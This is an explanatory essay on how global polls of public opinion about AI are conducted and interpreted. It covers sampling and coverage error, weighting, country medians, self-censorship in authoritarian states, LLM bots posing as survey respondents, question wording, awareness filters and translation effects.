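UNDP's Accelerator Labs, small teams that try out new approaches to development problems, have gathered opinions in some of the places that large AI surveys rarely cover. *What do we learn when we listen to the Global Majority* (Boy, 2025) compiles what 16 of these teams heard. In Guinea, people with little digital experience described using an AI assistant as "talking to robots" and feared not knowing who controlled it. Small shopkeepers in Ecuador thought AI had little to do with their daily lives. In Trinidad and Tobago, 46% of 211 people trusted AI to make decisions that could affect human lives and 42% did not. Boy warns that these findings are signals and don't represent national opinion, and a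 four-point gap among 211 people would mean little even in a random sample. The Ecuadorian shopkeepers' view is still informative because the usual scale from excitement to concern has no option for people who consider AI irrelevant.

### Doorsteps, telephones and online panels

In most countries, Gallup sends interviewers from door to door, so people don't need a telephone or an internet connection to be eligible. It divides the country into areas, draws 100 to 125 clusters of households and gives each interviewer a starting address. The interviewer follows a set route from there and calls at every third household, making up to three attempts at each. A computer program then picks one resident aged 15 or over at random. If that person refuses, the interviewer can't interview someone else in the household and has to move on to another one.

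For the 2025 World Risk Poll, Gallup interviewed people face to face in 93 countries and territories and by telephone in 46. It left out places too dangerous for interviewers, some thinly populated islands, and areas accessible only on foot, by animal or in a small boat. It also excluded people in barracks, dormitories and institutions. Gallup still says that in most years its World Poll samples represent more than 98% of the world's population aged 15 and over.

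China is a much larger exception. Gallup surveyed more than 3,000 people there with a web questionnaire, recruiting them from commercial opt-in panels with quotas for age, gender, region and education. The most rigorous global poll therefore used the same kind of sample as an ordinary online survey for about a sixth of humanity. If Gallup used this method again in 2026, its finding that 93% of Chinese respondents expected AI to improve their daily lives describes internet users who join survey panels.

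Pew Research Center also varies its method by country. For its 25-country survey in spring 2025, it interviewed people by telephone in 13 countries, in person in ten, including India, Kenya and Nigeria, and through panels recruited by random sampling in Australia and the United States (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025, *How People Around the World View AI*). Random sampling still leaves out people who decline to take part. Pew reports a cumulative response rate of about 3% for its American panel, after accounting for everyone who declined or dropped out at any stage.

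Ipsos surveys people mainly online. In autumn 2024 it polled 21 countries for Google. In 20 of them it combined its own online panels with partners' panels and river sampling, which invites people who are visiting a website or using an app. In the United States it used its KnowledgePanel, whose members are recruited from randomly drawn home addresses. Readers who compare the American and Nigerian figures are therefore comparing a probability sample with an opt-in one.

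In some countries, a much smaller share of people could join an online panel than in others. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technology, estimated in *Facts and Figures 2025* that 2.2 billion people, about a quarter of the world's population, were offline. Of these, 96% lived in low- and middle-income countries. Only 23% of people in low-income countries used the internet.

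Ipsos routinely gives the same warning about unrepresentative samples that appears in the FII Institute's report. In its notes, it names the countries concerned, including Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa, and advises readers to treat the results there as the views of the more "connected" part of society. The warning usually comes at the end of a report, and headline writers seldom include it.

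### Two samples of the same countries

Ipsos asked people how much they felt they knew about AI tools and applications, and within a few months of that poll, Pew asked how much they had heard or read about AI. Because the questions were similar, comparing the answers gives an idea of how much the sample matters.

| Country | Ipsos, autumn 2024: know nothing at all | Pew, early to mid-2025: heard or read nothing |
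|---|---|---|
| India | 9% | 35% |
| Nigeria | 6% | 32% |
| South Africa | 10% | 34% |
| Brazil | 15% | 30% |
| Mexico | 10% | 27% |
| France | 32% | 8% |
| United States | 21% | 5% |

In France and the United States, more people told Ipsos they knew nothing about AI than told Pew they had heard nothing about it. This is expected, because people can hear about AI without feeling they know anything about it. In the five middle-income countries, where Pew interviewed people at home and Ipsos recruited online, more people said they had heard nothing than said they knew nothing. The difference between the questions should have raised the Ipsos figures there too, so the effect of sampling is probably larger than the gaps in the table.

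The samples also differ in how respondents feel about AI. In Pew's survey, Brazilians and Americans gave almost identical answers, with 48% of Brazilians and 50% of Americans more concerned than excited and 10% of each more excited than concerned. When Ipsos asked people to choose among four answers, 65% of Brazilians were wholly or mostly excited, against 38% of Americans. The firms asked different questions, but each asked Brazilians and Americans the same one, so wording alone is unlikely to explain why Ipsos found a gap of 27 points and Pew found hardly any. Brazilians who belong to online panels probably like AI more than other Brazilians do. Some people may also answer an interviewer at home differently from a web form, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

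*Online Surveys in Latin America* (2023), by Castorena, Lupu and colleagues, examined nine online surveys from six countries. It found high levels of bias even where internet access was widespread. Weighting the samples to match the population, the usual adjustment, did little to reduce that bias.

Figures on AI use suggest the same thing. In the Ipsos survey, 54% of Brazilians had used an AI application in the previous 12 months. Well over a year later, Gallup found that only 40% had ever used AI, ABC Color reports. In a newer edition of the Google survey, Ipsos (2026) found that more than half of respondents in 20 of 21 countries had used AI within a year, but Cave reported that most people in Gallup's median country had never tried it.

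Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) estimates that 17.8% of the world's working-age people used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, with only 26 economies above 30%. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) describes the method, which uses no interviews. The company starts from anonymized data on how people use its software, then adjusts for differences in devices, internet access and population. The estimate is imperfect. It covers three months rather than a year, and its American figure of 31.3% looks low given Gallup's finding that 68% of Americans had tried AI at some time. Even so, the estimate is more consistent with Gallup's numbers than with the idea that most people almost everywhere already use AI.

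### How far the missing people could move a result

Coverage error arises when part of the population could never have been sampled and would have answered differently. Let *c* be the share of a country that is online, *p* the support for a policy among those people, and *q* the support among everyone else. True support in the whole country is then

*S* = *c* × *p* + (1 − *c*) × *q*.

An online poll can estimate support among people who are online, and official statistics give their share of the population, but support among people who are offline remains unknown. Suppose that 40% of a country is online and 60% of those people support a policy. These supporters make up 24% of the population (0.4 × 60%). Without further information, national support could be anywhere from 24%, if nobody offline supports the policy, to 84%, if everybody offline does.

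The width of that range is the share of people who are offline. Interviewing 100,000 internet users instead of 1,000 would give a more precise *p* but leave the range 60 points wide. Even unanimous support online could not prove that most people in the country agreed, because only 40% of the population is online.

These limits are extreme, since people offline are unlikely to be unanimous, but narrowing the range requires an assumption about their views. If their support is within 20 points of the online figure, so between 40% and 80%, national support is between 48% and 72%, and the policy may or may not have a majority. If the two groups are within 10 points of each other, national support is between 54% and 66%, and the policy has a majority. Choosing between these assumptions would require evidence from people offline.

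The same calculation applies to the whole world. About 74% of people are online, so even in a perfect random sample of the world's internet users, support would have to reach about 68% to guarantee a majority of humanity (0.74 × 68% is just over half). The 85% who favoured a worldwide regulatory framework in the FII Institute's survey would meet that threshold if the respondents were such a sample. Support for a pause in the six-country POLITICO poll was around half, which would fall well short even if people in other countries felt the same way.

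### What weighting can repair

Pollsters reply that they weight their results before publishing them, so that members of a group with too few interviews count for more. Suppose 30% of a country's adults have a degree, but 80% of an online sample do. If 70% of the graduates in the sample support a policy and 50% of the others do, the unweighted result is 66%. Counting each group in its true proportion removes the error from interviewing too many graduates and lowers the result to 56% (0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 50%).

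Weighting works as long as the non-graduates in the sample resemble those outside it. Suppose that half of the country's non-graduates are offline and that only 30% of them support the policy. True support is then 49% (0.3 × 70% + 0.35 × 50% + 0.35 × 30%), so the weighted poll shows a majority that doesn't exist. The pollster can't correct for this by giving online non-graduates more weight, because their opinions differ from those of offline non-graduates.

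There is good reason to expect people in online panels to view AI differently from people outside them. Poushter and colleagues found that people who are online almost constantly are more likely than others to be mainly excited about AI. They had also heard more about it in every country surveyed. In Poland, for example, 68% of near-constant users had heard or read a lot about AI, against 26% of those online less often. Online panels select for heavy internet use, and weighting by age, sex, region and education removes only the part of its effect that follows from those traits.

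A pollster could add internet use to the weighting if the sample included some people who are rarely online. If the sample includes nobody offline, there are no interviews to give more weight. The pollster would have to visit or telephone some of the missing people, which costs more than an online survey.

### Country medians and population weights

Even perfect national samples can produce different world figures, depending on how the pollster combines them. Suppose three countries have populations of 1,400 million, 60 million and 10 million, and 30%, 55% and 60% of their people, respectively, are concerned about AI. The median country result is 55%, but only 459 million of the 1,470 million people are concerned, or about 31%. A headline based on the median would wrongly suggest that most people are concerned.

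The effect is smaller but still present in real surveys, which cover more countries of middling size. In Pew's spring 2025 survey, the median share of people who were mainly concerned about AI was 34% across 25 countries. Weighting the national results by approximate total population gives about 29%. India accounts for most of the drop because it has around 40% of the combined population and only 19% of Indians were mainly concerned. That low figure is partly due to the roughly one quarter of Indians who chose none of the three answers, and they can't be assumed to be unworried.

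A population-weighted total also depends heavily on the quality of a few surveys. A ten-point error in India would move the total by about four points, while the same error in Hungary would barely change it. If Pew could add China, India and China would dominate the result, and the Chinese data would probably come from an opt-in panel.

Ipsos warns that its "global country average" is not adjusted for population and is not meant as a world total. Survey methods can't settle whether a claim to a global majority should count countries or people, because that is a question of political principle.

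### Answers under authoritarian rule

Some people answer polls without giving their real opinion. This matters for polls on AI because China and Vietnam, which topped Gallup's ranking of optimism about AI, are one-party states whose governments promote it as a national project. A Chinese respondent who doubts that AI will help the country might prefer not to tell a pollster.

Researchers study such caution with list experiments. They split a sample at random and show the first half, say, three harmless statements. The second half sees the same statements plus a sensitive one, such as support for the government. Respondents report only how many statements they agree with, so nobody can tell who supports the government. If the first group agrees with 1.8 statements on average and the second with 2.4, about 60% of people must support it. The researchers then compare that share with the answers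 to a direct question.

In China the gap can be large. Robinson and Tannenberg (2019), in *Self-censorship of regime support in authoritarian states*, ran four list experiments in a web survey. Direct questions produced 24.5 to 26.5 percentage points more support for the regime than the lists did. Carter, Carter and Schick (2024), in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, found that more than 90% of people supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but only 50% to 70% in list experiments. They regard the list figures as an upper limit, since some people may not trust the list either. They advise scholars to stop using direct questions to measure political opinion in China.

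Other researchers think the method itself exaggerates the gap. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023) studied Vladimir Putin's popularity in Russia, where list experiments suggested that polls overstated it by 10 to 20 points. They also ran placebo lists, on subjects that people had no reason to lie about, and these also produced figures that were too low, possibly because people lose count or count carelessly when a list gets longer. The team concluded that Putin was probably about as popular as the polls indicated. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) reviewed three decades of list experiments on many subjects and found that the typical distortion was below ten points.

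List experiments are also imprecise. If 2,000 respondents are split into two equal groups, and their counts typically differ from the average by about one statement, the margin of error is nearly nine percentage points, compared with 2.2 for a direct question. A single experiment therefore can't distinguish well between moderate and severe self-censorship. The Chinese studies agree closely enough to make some concealment likely, but the amount is still disputed.

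These experiments measured support for rulers, a more dangerous subject than AI. If Chinese respondents overstated their optimism about AI by as much as Robinson and Tannenberg found they overstated support for the regime, correcting for it would lower Gallup's 93% to about 68%, close to Israel's 69%. Most Chinese respondents would still be optimistic, but China would no longer stand out, and a population-weighted world total would drop by several points. Self-censorship could have a larger effect on answers about whether the government should halt AI development, because calling for a halt would come closer to criticizing official policy.

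### Respondents who are not people

Online panels pay people small sums for completing surveys, which has long attracted careless and dishonest answers. Pew Research Center demonstrated this in 2022 by asking members of an opt-in sample whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Twelve per cent of those under 30 said they were, though the true figure is practically zero. Pew has argued, based on such tests, that opt-in polls can greatly exaggerate rare opinions, especially among young adults.

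Language models make false respondents much harder to spot. *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (PNAS, 2025) describes a program, built by the political scientist Sean Westwood, that takes surveys by itself. The program adopts a persona with an age, income and education, stores its earlier answers to stay consistent, and adjusts its written replies to the persona's schooling. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, which pollsters use to catch bots and inattentive people. When Westwood gave it tasks that a computer can do but most people can't, it answered as if it couldn't do them.

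Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 false responses, at about five cents each, would have been enough to reverse the leader in any of seven national polls before the 2024 US presidential election. Those races were nearly tied. Most results on AI have larger gaps, so reversing them would take more false responses. In the American part of the POLITICO poll, a pause led by 17 points among 2,064 people. Erasing that lead would take about 350 added responses in favour of continuing, or some 15% of the enlarged sample. They would cost less than $20, so the difficulty would be getting that many false accounts into the panel.

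Panel companies reply that they have defences outside the questionnaire, such as checking identity documents, payment details and devices, and removing accounts that behave suspiciously. Westwood tested his program mainly against checks inside the survey. He showed that such fraud is possible but did not measure how common it is. No one has established what share of respondents in the published AI polls were programs. A small number of programs answering at random would not overturn a majority of 85%, but an organized group with an interest in AI policy would have reason to make its programs favour one answer.

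The risk of false respondents depends on how the pollster recruits. Nobody can add them to a sample that Gallup's interviewers draw by walking from house to house in Malawi, and it is difficult to add them to a panel that recruits by drawing home addresses. Opt-in panels are the most exposed, because anyone with an email address may be able to apply. These panels supply much of the evidence on AI from middle-income countries, as well as the Chinese sample in the World Risk Poll.

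## How question wording changes the result

Even with a perfect sample and honest answers, poll results can change with the wording of a question or its answer options. This is called a wording effect. In their 37-country surveys of 2026, Pew Research Center and Gallup asked about feelings toward AI in very different ways, and their headline findings seem to contradict each other. Pew found more concern than excitement almost everywhere, while Gallup found more positive feelings than negative ones.

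### One answer or several

Pew Research Center (2026) asks how people feel about "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life". Respondents choose one of three answers: more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. Gallup instead asks a separate yes/no question about each of several emotions. Its positive total includes everyone who felt curious, happy or excited, and its negative total includes everyone who felt worried, sad or angry.

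While Gallup was developing these questions, a woman in India told its interviewers that she was "70% hopeful and 30% worried". Pew would probably record her as more excited than concerned, so its results would not show her worry. Gallup would count her as both positive and negative. If her feelings were evenly balanced, Pew would put her in the middle category, which counts toward neither side, while Gallup would still count her on both.

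Enough people with mixed feelings can reverse a headline. The table shows how the two methods would treat the same 100 invented people.

| People | Feelings about AI | Pew's record | Gallup's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Worried only | More concerned | Negative |
| 25 | Worried, and a little curious | More concerned | Positive and negative |
| 20 | Worried and excited in equal parts | Equally both | Positive and negative |
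| 25 | Mildly curious, not worried | Equally both, as the nearest answer | Positive |
| 15 | Excited, not worried | More excited | Positive |

Pew's and Gallup's questions produce opposite results for the same 100 people, and both results are correct. On Pew's question, 40 are mainly concerned and 15 mainly excited, so concern leads by 25 points. On Gallup's questions, 85 are positive and 60 negative, so positive feelings lead by 25 points.

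The fourth row matters because Pew's question has no answer for people who feel neither concern nor excitement. Some of them presumably choose "equally both". In the United States, 52% told Pew in June 2026 that they were more concerned than excited and 37% chose "equally both", so 89% reported at least as much concern as excitement. When Gallup asked Americans who had heard of AI, 74% said they were worried, according to Punto Informatico's *Gli americani hanno paura dell'AI, ma la usano*. Some of the difference may come from people with weak feelings who chose Pew's middle answer. "Concerned" is also a milder word than "worried", so a person can be concerned about something without being worried about it.

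Gallup's positive total depends heavily on curiosity. Punto Informatico reports that in the median country, 64% were curious about AI, 39% happy and 34% excited. Curiosity was the most common emotion in 29 of the 37 countries. Gallup's chief executive, Jon Clifton, called the prevailing emotions "overwhelmingly positive" in *Why the world is more optimistic about AI than the US*, a GZERO Media interview presented in partnership with Microsoft. But people can be curious about something without welcoming it. In a country with exactly those median figures, the positive total without curiosity could be anywhere from 39%, if everyone who was excited was also happy, to 73%, if nobody was both. The average negative total was 41%, so the published figures don't show whether positive feelings would still be more common than negative ones.

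Wording can't explain the whole gap between the two surveys, however. They cover different countries, Gallup began interviewing two months after Pew, and Gallup puts these questions only to people who have heard of AI. Pew asks about the *increased* use of AI in daily life, which directs attention to a change in society, whereas Gallup asks about AI itself. Someone who enjoys using a chatbot may still dislike the prospect of encountering one at the bank, the doctor's and their child's school. To isolate the effect of wording, a pollster would have to ask both questions in one survey, each to a random half of the sample.

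Americans are unusually negative in both surveys, and Israelis are unusually positive. Wording seems to have changed the level of concern more than the ranking of the countries.

Keeping the wording fixed also helps track change, because a constant bias largely cancels out. Using the same question, Pew Research Center found that the share who were mainly concerned rose within a year by nine points in Sweden, eight in Poland and seven in the Netherlands. Among Americans aged 18 to 34, it rose from 40% in 2024 to 55% in 2026.

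Pew has changed its American question once. The November 2021 version referred to computer programs, and 37% of respondents were mainly concerned. With the current wording, the figure was 38% in December 2022 and 52% in summer 2023. The change of wording is unlikely to explain this rise, because the last two surveys used the same question.

### What Gallup learned from 48 interviews

Before a large survey, pollsters sometimes hold cognitive interviews, in which a small number of people answer draft questions and explain what they took them to mean. Gallup held 48 such interviews in four countries. In one draft question, Gallup asked whether AI made people "more hopeful or more worried" about the future. Lau and Nugroho report that people had plenty to say but objected to having to choose.

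Some participants were both hopeful and worried. A man in South Africa was proud of ChatGPT, which he called his company's 15th employee, but he was uneasy about jobs in his country and afraid that "this thing is gonna kill us". A British participant was not very worried personally but worried about people starting their careers. Others distinguished today's AI from what it might become. Gallup dropped the question that made people choose and adopted the separate yes/no questions.

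The full survey again showed a difference between what people expected for themselves and for others. Chalfant reports that in 25 countries, most people who had heard of AI expected it to improve their own daily lives, but majorities expected it to benefit their country in only 18. A company that wants to show public optimism will therefore get a more favorable result by asking people about their own lives.

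Gallup also had trouble defining AI. It tried the sentence "AI enables computers or other devices to do things that usually require human thinking", which confused more people than it helped. The final definition mentions common uses, such as writing text, making images and answering questions, and names tools that people in each country are likely to know. This made the survey easier to answer and matched how most participants already understood the term, as chatbots. But it limits what the results can support. A Nigerian who says she is happy about AI after hearing that description is reacting to something like ChatGPT, and her answer doesn't show whether she thinks companies should build machines that outperform every human.

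Cognitive interviews can reveal misunderstandings but can't measure how common they are. If one person in ten misreads a question, a random sample of 48 people has a less than 1% chance (0.9 to the power of 48) of including nobody who misreads it. Dividing the 48 evenly would give 12 people per country, and the chance for a random sample of 12 is about 28%. Gallup held none of these interviews in China, Vietnam or Egypt, which are near the top or bottom of its ranking. Lau and Nugroho say Gallup will keep checking whether its definition produces comparable answers in different places.

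### The awareness filter

A filter question decides who gets the questions that follow. Gallup first asks whether people have heard of AI, and those who haven't skip the questions about use and attitudes. This is sensible, since their answers would mostly be guesses, but it means that the published percentages refer to part of the population. If *A* is the share of adults who have heard of AI and *p* the share of those adults who are positive about it, then the share of all adults recorded as positive is

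*A* × *p*.

Suppose a poll asks only people who have heard of AI how they feel about it. If 50% of adults have heard of AI and 60% of those feel positive, then 30% of all adults have said they feel positive. A headline saying that 60% of the country feels positive would double that figure. The other half of the country can't be counted as negative either, because they weren't asked.

In Gallup's median country, 81% had heard of AI. If only those people are asked how they feel about it, about 62% of them would have to be positive before the pollster could say that most adults were (0.81 × 62% is just over half). This filter doesn't change whether positive or negative feelings lead within a country, because it reduces both by the same proportion, but it does affect claims about majorities and comparisons between countries with very different levels of awareness.

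Leaving out people who have heard nothing about AI may also make a country look more optimistic than it would in Pew Research Center's polling, which includes them. In Germany, Pew found that 26% of people who had heard a lot about AI were mainly concerned and 15% mainly excited. Among those who had heard little or nothing, 41% were mainly concerned and 8% mainly excited. Pew saw the same tendency in many countries. But concern was more common than excitement even among Germans who had heard a lot about AI, so leaving out the rest would not have made Germany look optimistic in Pew's survey.

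*Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) notes a less visible filter in the previous year's survey. In a few countries, people who knew less about AI were less likely to give any answer, and in several the same was true of people with less education. When a pollster leaves such people out of a percentage, the result again describes a more informed group than the population.

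News reports often describe the respondents inaccurately. Chalfant's article attributes the results on daily life to adults "who are aware of AI", but its headline refers to "adults worldwide". Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, opened with the positive feelings of people "who use AI", a smaller group than those who have heard of it. He also reported that a median of 43% used AI tools daily, but 43% is the share who had ever used them. Even in the United States, only 23% used them daily.

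### Costs, conditions and middle options

Pollsters have more wording choices to make when they ask about policies than when they ask about feelings. In a question about pausing AI development, they can mention the downsides of a pause, whether rival countries would also stop, how long the pause would last, or what disaster it might prevent.

A pollster can measure the effect of each choice by dividing one sample at random and changing a single feature of the question between groups. Any sizeable difference in the answers must then come from that feature. Splitting 2,000 people into two halves gives a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points for the difference between them. Splitting them into four groups of 500, each with its own version of the question, gives about 6.2 points for the difference between any two groups. An ordinary national poll is therefore large enough to test whether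 mentioning China or extinction makes a substantial difference.

Mentioning a policy's drawbacks in the question can greatly reduce support for it. In January 2003, two months before the invasion of Iraq, 68% of Americans told Pew they favoured military action to end Saddam Hussein's rule. When the question added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties, support fell to 43%.

Among the polls described here, the only evidence of how wording affects support for stopping AI comes from comparing separate surveys, mostly American, whose dates, samples and wordings all differ. These comparisons suggest that the answer options matter a good deal. The American polls of September 2026 that found 12% and 30% support for a halt also offered a slowdown. The POLITICO poll, which found 48%, did not, so people who wanted a slowdown had to choose between a pause and carrying on, or say they didn't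 know. Conditions may matter too, because a halt with a reason and an end is easier to accept than one with neither. The halt in the 30% poll would last only until someone had evaluated the systems' safety, and the 64% support in FLI's 2025 poll was for a pause until advanced AI is proven safe.

Database averages hide these differences. Ready Research pools similar questions and calculates an average level of agreement for each group:

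| Group of questions | Questions | Countries | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety testing | 4 | 2 | 75.8% |
| Ban on superintelligence | 5 | 1 | 62.8% |
| International governance of AI | 10 | 10 | 61.6% |
| International treaty on AI | 4 | 1 | 59.5% |
| Six-month pause | 6 | 2 | 59% |

A ban on superintelligence seems more popular than a six-month pause, even though it is more drastic. All five questions about the ban come from a single organization, so its wording may explain the difference. People may also find it easier to support banning a machine that doesn't exist than pausing work on the ones they use. The data here on support for a pause, a ban or a treaty come from only one or two countries. The average for international governance covers ten countries, but it doesn't measure support for any particular rule.

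Answers to questions about extinction vary even more. Average agreement is 54% in a group of questions about concern over extinction, but 28.2% in a group about how people perceive the risk. A third group, which combines extinction with other catastrophes and covers ten countries, averages 49.2%. People can consistently worry about an event they think is unlikely, so a campaigner who says that half the public "fears extinction" should specify whether people were concerned about it or expected it.

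Mentioning a rival changes what a person has to weigh. In the POLITICO poll, the share of Britons who would put safety first even if their country fell behind was about the same as the share who wanted a pause. This suggests the prospect of falling behind doesn't eliminate support for caution in Britain. But the poll put both questions to the same people, who may have wanted to sound consistent, and it didn't test the pause question with a rival added.

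Some questions offer unequal alternatives. Google reports that 58% of people worldwide thought it more important to foster AI innovation "in science and medicine" than to protect industries through regulation, which 41% preferred. The figures appear to come from Ipsos's (2026) online survey of about 21,000 adults in 21 countries. As Google describes it, the choice was between cures for diseases and protection for industries, rather than protection for patients, workers or children. Someone who wants strict safety tests for AI could easily choose innovation in medicine. In the FII Institute's survey, which did not make people give up anything, 85% supported a worldwide framework of rules.

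Google claimed a "clear mandate for responsibility and collaboration", citing the 74% who expressed confidence in technology companies to oversee AI. In Ready Research's database, trust in technology companies to manage AI averages 43.7% across 11 questions from ten countries. Gallup asked more narrowly whether people trust AI to provide accurate information, and in the median country 36% trusted it a lot or completely. All three numbers could be reported as public trust in AI, although confidence in a company's oversight has little to do with whether its AI gives accurate information.

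An Italian poll by the research firm SWG in September 2026 shows how both sides of an argument can use an answer that has a condition attached. Punto Informatico reports that 49% of Italians considered the development of AI positive and 45% considered it worrying. But only 4% wanted to encourage AI without reservations, and nearly all the rest of the 49% wanted it kept under control. An AI company could accurately say that more Italians are positive than worried, while a campaign for regulation could accurately say that about 90% are either worried or want control.

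### Extinction against jobs and children

Campaigners also test wordings to decide which to use. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) compared messages about AI risks to find out which would move people to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They surveyed 1,063 Americans through online panels on 20 and 21 October 2025. The 18 messages were split evenly among six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk, including human extinction.

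The researchers used maximum difference scaling. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly picked messages, and chose the most and least compelling. Each message appeared about 3,500 times in total. A message scores well if people often choose it as the most compelling and rarely as the least.

Jobs scored highest, followed by children. Existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should talk about jobs and children. They offer psychological reasons why extinction fails to persuade, including people's wish to avoid thinking about death.

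The scores are relative, so they can't show how many people reject the message about extinction. Someone who finds all 18 messages convincing still has to name a worst one each time. The method also didn't measure support for any policy. Extinction could therefore come last in this test even though 63% of Americans told POLITICO's pollster 11 months later that AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. The news had also changed in those 11 months.

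Each theme's score also rested on only three messages. Mental health scored badly mainly because of one message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality. Without it, the theme's average was zero, because people chose the other two messages as best about as often as they chose them as worst. A better message about extinction might also have raised that theme's score, though the researchers found that a message's theme mattered more than its style. Their focus groups give a reason for caution about jobs, the highest-scoring theme. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

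If campaigners follow the advice to win over the public with messages about jobs, a later majority for "strong regulation of AI" will include many people who want protection from unemployment. That majority would not show that the public supports a ban on superintelligence, even if the campaigners wanted one from the start.

### Translation and habits of answering

A survey in 37 countries uses 37 or more versions of its questionnaire. Even "excited" is difficult to translate. Punto Informatico gives Gallup's 34% as "eccitato", which in Italian can suggest agitation or sexual arousal. "Entusiasta" sounds more natural but also more approving. The newspaper's choice doesn't affect Gallup's data, but questionnaire translators face the same choice, and fewer respondents may choose the more approving word.

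People with the same opinion may also answer differently because some tend to say yes whatever the question, which survey researchers call acquiescence. Gallup's yes/no format is vulnerable to this. Suppose that 10% of a country's people say yes to every emotion, and that among the other 90%, 50% are positive and 30% negative. Gallup would record 55% as positive and 37% as negative. Both totals are too high, but the lead only falls from 20 points to 18. Comparing the positive total with that of a country where nobody answers this way would therefore be more misleading than comparing the two countries' leads.

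Researchers often find that East Asian respondents favour the middle of a scale, while some Latin American samples use the ends more. This could affect answers to Pew's question, whose middle option is "equally both". The 61% of South Koreans who chose that option may have balanced feelings or may be reluctant to pick a side, and a single question isn't enough to tell which.

Even when a question is translated clearly, people in different countries can understand it differently. Morning Consult, a US polling company, asked roughly 1,000 adults in each of several countries whether AI was a major threat, a minor threat or no threat to their country. China had the second-lowest level of fear. The company warned that Chinese respondents might give more confident answers because the question was about threats to the nation. Americans answering the same question may be thinking of their jobs. The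 company also excluded people with no opinion from its averages, which has much the same effect as a filter question.

Researchers use tests of measurement invariance to check whether questions work in the same way in different groups. Suppose that people in two countries rate their worry from 1 to 5 on three subjects: jobs, misuse of AI and loss of control. For each subject, a simple model of the average answer is

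answer = *a* + *b* × worry,

where "worry" is the underlying feeling, *b* is how strongly the answer responds to it, and *a* is the starting point. If *b* is the same in both countries, researchers can compare how worry relates to other things, such as age. To compare average levels of worry, they also need *a* to be the same.

Suppose underlying worry is 2 and *b* is 1 in both countries. In the first country, *a* is 1 for all three subjects, so every answer averages 3. In the second, a translator used a word closer to "chaos" for "loss of control", which raises *a* to 1.5 for that subject and the average answer to 3.5, although people are no more worried. The test can identify the faulty question because answers on the other two subjects still average 3 in both countries.

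The test can't distinguish greater worry from a habit of giving higher ratings, which is a problem for world polls. If people in one country rate everything half a point higher out of habit, all three answers go up together. The test also needs several questions on the same subject, so Pew can't apply it to a single question about concern and excitement. Gallup's set of emotions would suit it better.

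### Findings that hold under different wordings

If pollsters who use different wordings keep getting the same result, no single wording can explain it. This is a good reply to concerns about wording, and it supports some findings about AI, though fewer than campaigners and companies cite.

Mixed feelings about AI are the best-supported finding. In Pew's forced-choice question, "equally both" was the most common answer in about half the countries. Gillespie and colleagues found that 68% of people in 47 countries were optimistic and 61% were worried. These add up to 129%, so at least 29% must have been both. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that almost equal numbers are excited and nervous, and that they are often the same people. Gallup's averages of 72% positive and 41% negative mean that at least 13% and at most 41% had both kinds of feeling. Punto Informatico, paraphrasing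 Gallup's Pablo Diego-Rosell, therefore overstates the overlap when it writes that most people are curious, optimistic and worried at once.

People in rich countries also tend to be more worried about AI than people in poorer ones under several question wordings, with exceptions such as Singapore. Gillespie and colleagues found that worry was the dominant emotion in many advanced economies and optimism in emerging ones, which fits the regional pattern that Stanford HAI found across several surveys. In Pew's data, however, people in middle-income countries were less concerned but not more excited. The evidence that people in poorer countries are less worried is therefore stronger than the evidence that they are more enthusiastic.

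People widely expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in their country, but the result changes when the question is about their own jobs. GovAI found in its review that people generally think AI is more likely to raise unemployment than to lower it, while most North Americans and Europeans don't expect it to replace them in the next few years. That would help explain why the UNDP's survey, which was about people's own employment, gave a more hopeful result than Pew's.

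General support for regulation persists across many question wordings, including some that mention a drawback. A Eurobarometer survey cited by Punto Informatico found that 82% of Italians wanted AI carefully regulated even if that limited developers. Google's result shows that support can fall well below a majority when the alternative is medical progress.

Agreement between surveys is weaker evidence when the surveys share a flaw. If several pollsters recruit from similar online panels, changing the wording won't reach the people they all miss. If people in one country tend to avoid strong answers, that may affect their responses to every questionnaire. Shared flaws like these matter less for the finding on regulation than for the ranking of countries by worry, because the finding requires only a majority within each country, not a precise comparison between countries.

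Support for a halt to AI development changes greatly with the wording of the question. In the United States, where pollsters have asked about it most often, support ranges from 12% to 64%, depending on whether people can choose a slowdown instead and whether the question says development may resume once the systems have been shown to be safe.

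## What respondents know and how settled their opinions are

Many people know too little about AI to have formed a firm view before the interview, so a pollster's wording can change their answers more easily.

### How much people know about AI

In its 2026 survey, Pew Research Center asked people how much they had heard or read about AI. In the median high-income country, 50% had heard a lot and 9% nothing at all. In the median middle-income country, 27% had heard a lot and 28% nothing. The share who had heard a lot grew within a year in 11 countries. Adults under 35 were more likely to have heard a lot than those aged 50 or over in all 36 countries where Pew could compare the two groups. In Spain, the shares were 67% and 16%.

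Uncertainty follows a similar pattern. When Pew asked whether AI would lead to more or fewer jobs over the next 20 years, a median of 22% in high-income countries and 34% in middle-income countries were not sure. In some middle-income countries, Pew found about 40% or more unsure. This changes how we should read the contrast between worried rich countries and calmer poor ones. The medians for people who expect fewer jobs are 55% and 36%, a gap of 19 points. Without the people who were unsure, they become roughly 71% and 55%, a gap of 16. (The calculation is rough, because the medians for different answers may come from different countries.)

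Age differences within countries also show that a low figure for worry can come from people who have no opinion, so a company is wrong to report it as optimism. In the Philippines, 36% of adults under 35 expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 11% of those aged 50 or over do. Older people in Pew's survey were generally no more likely than younger ones to think AI would create jobs, but they were more often unsure.

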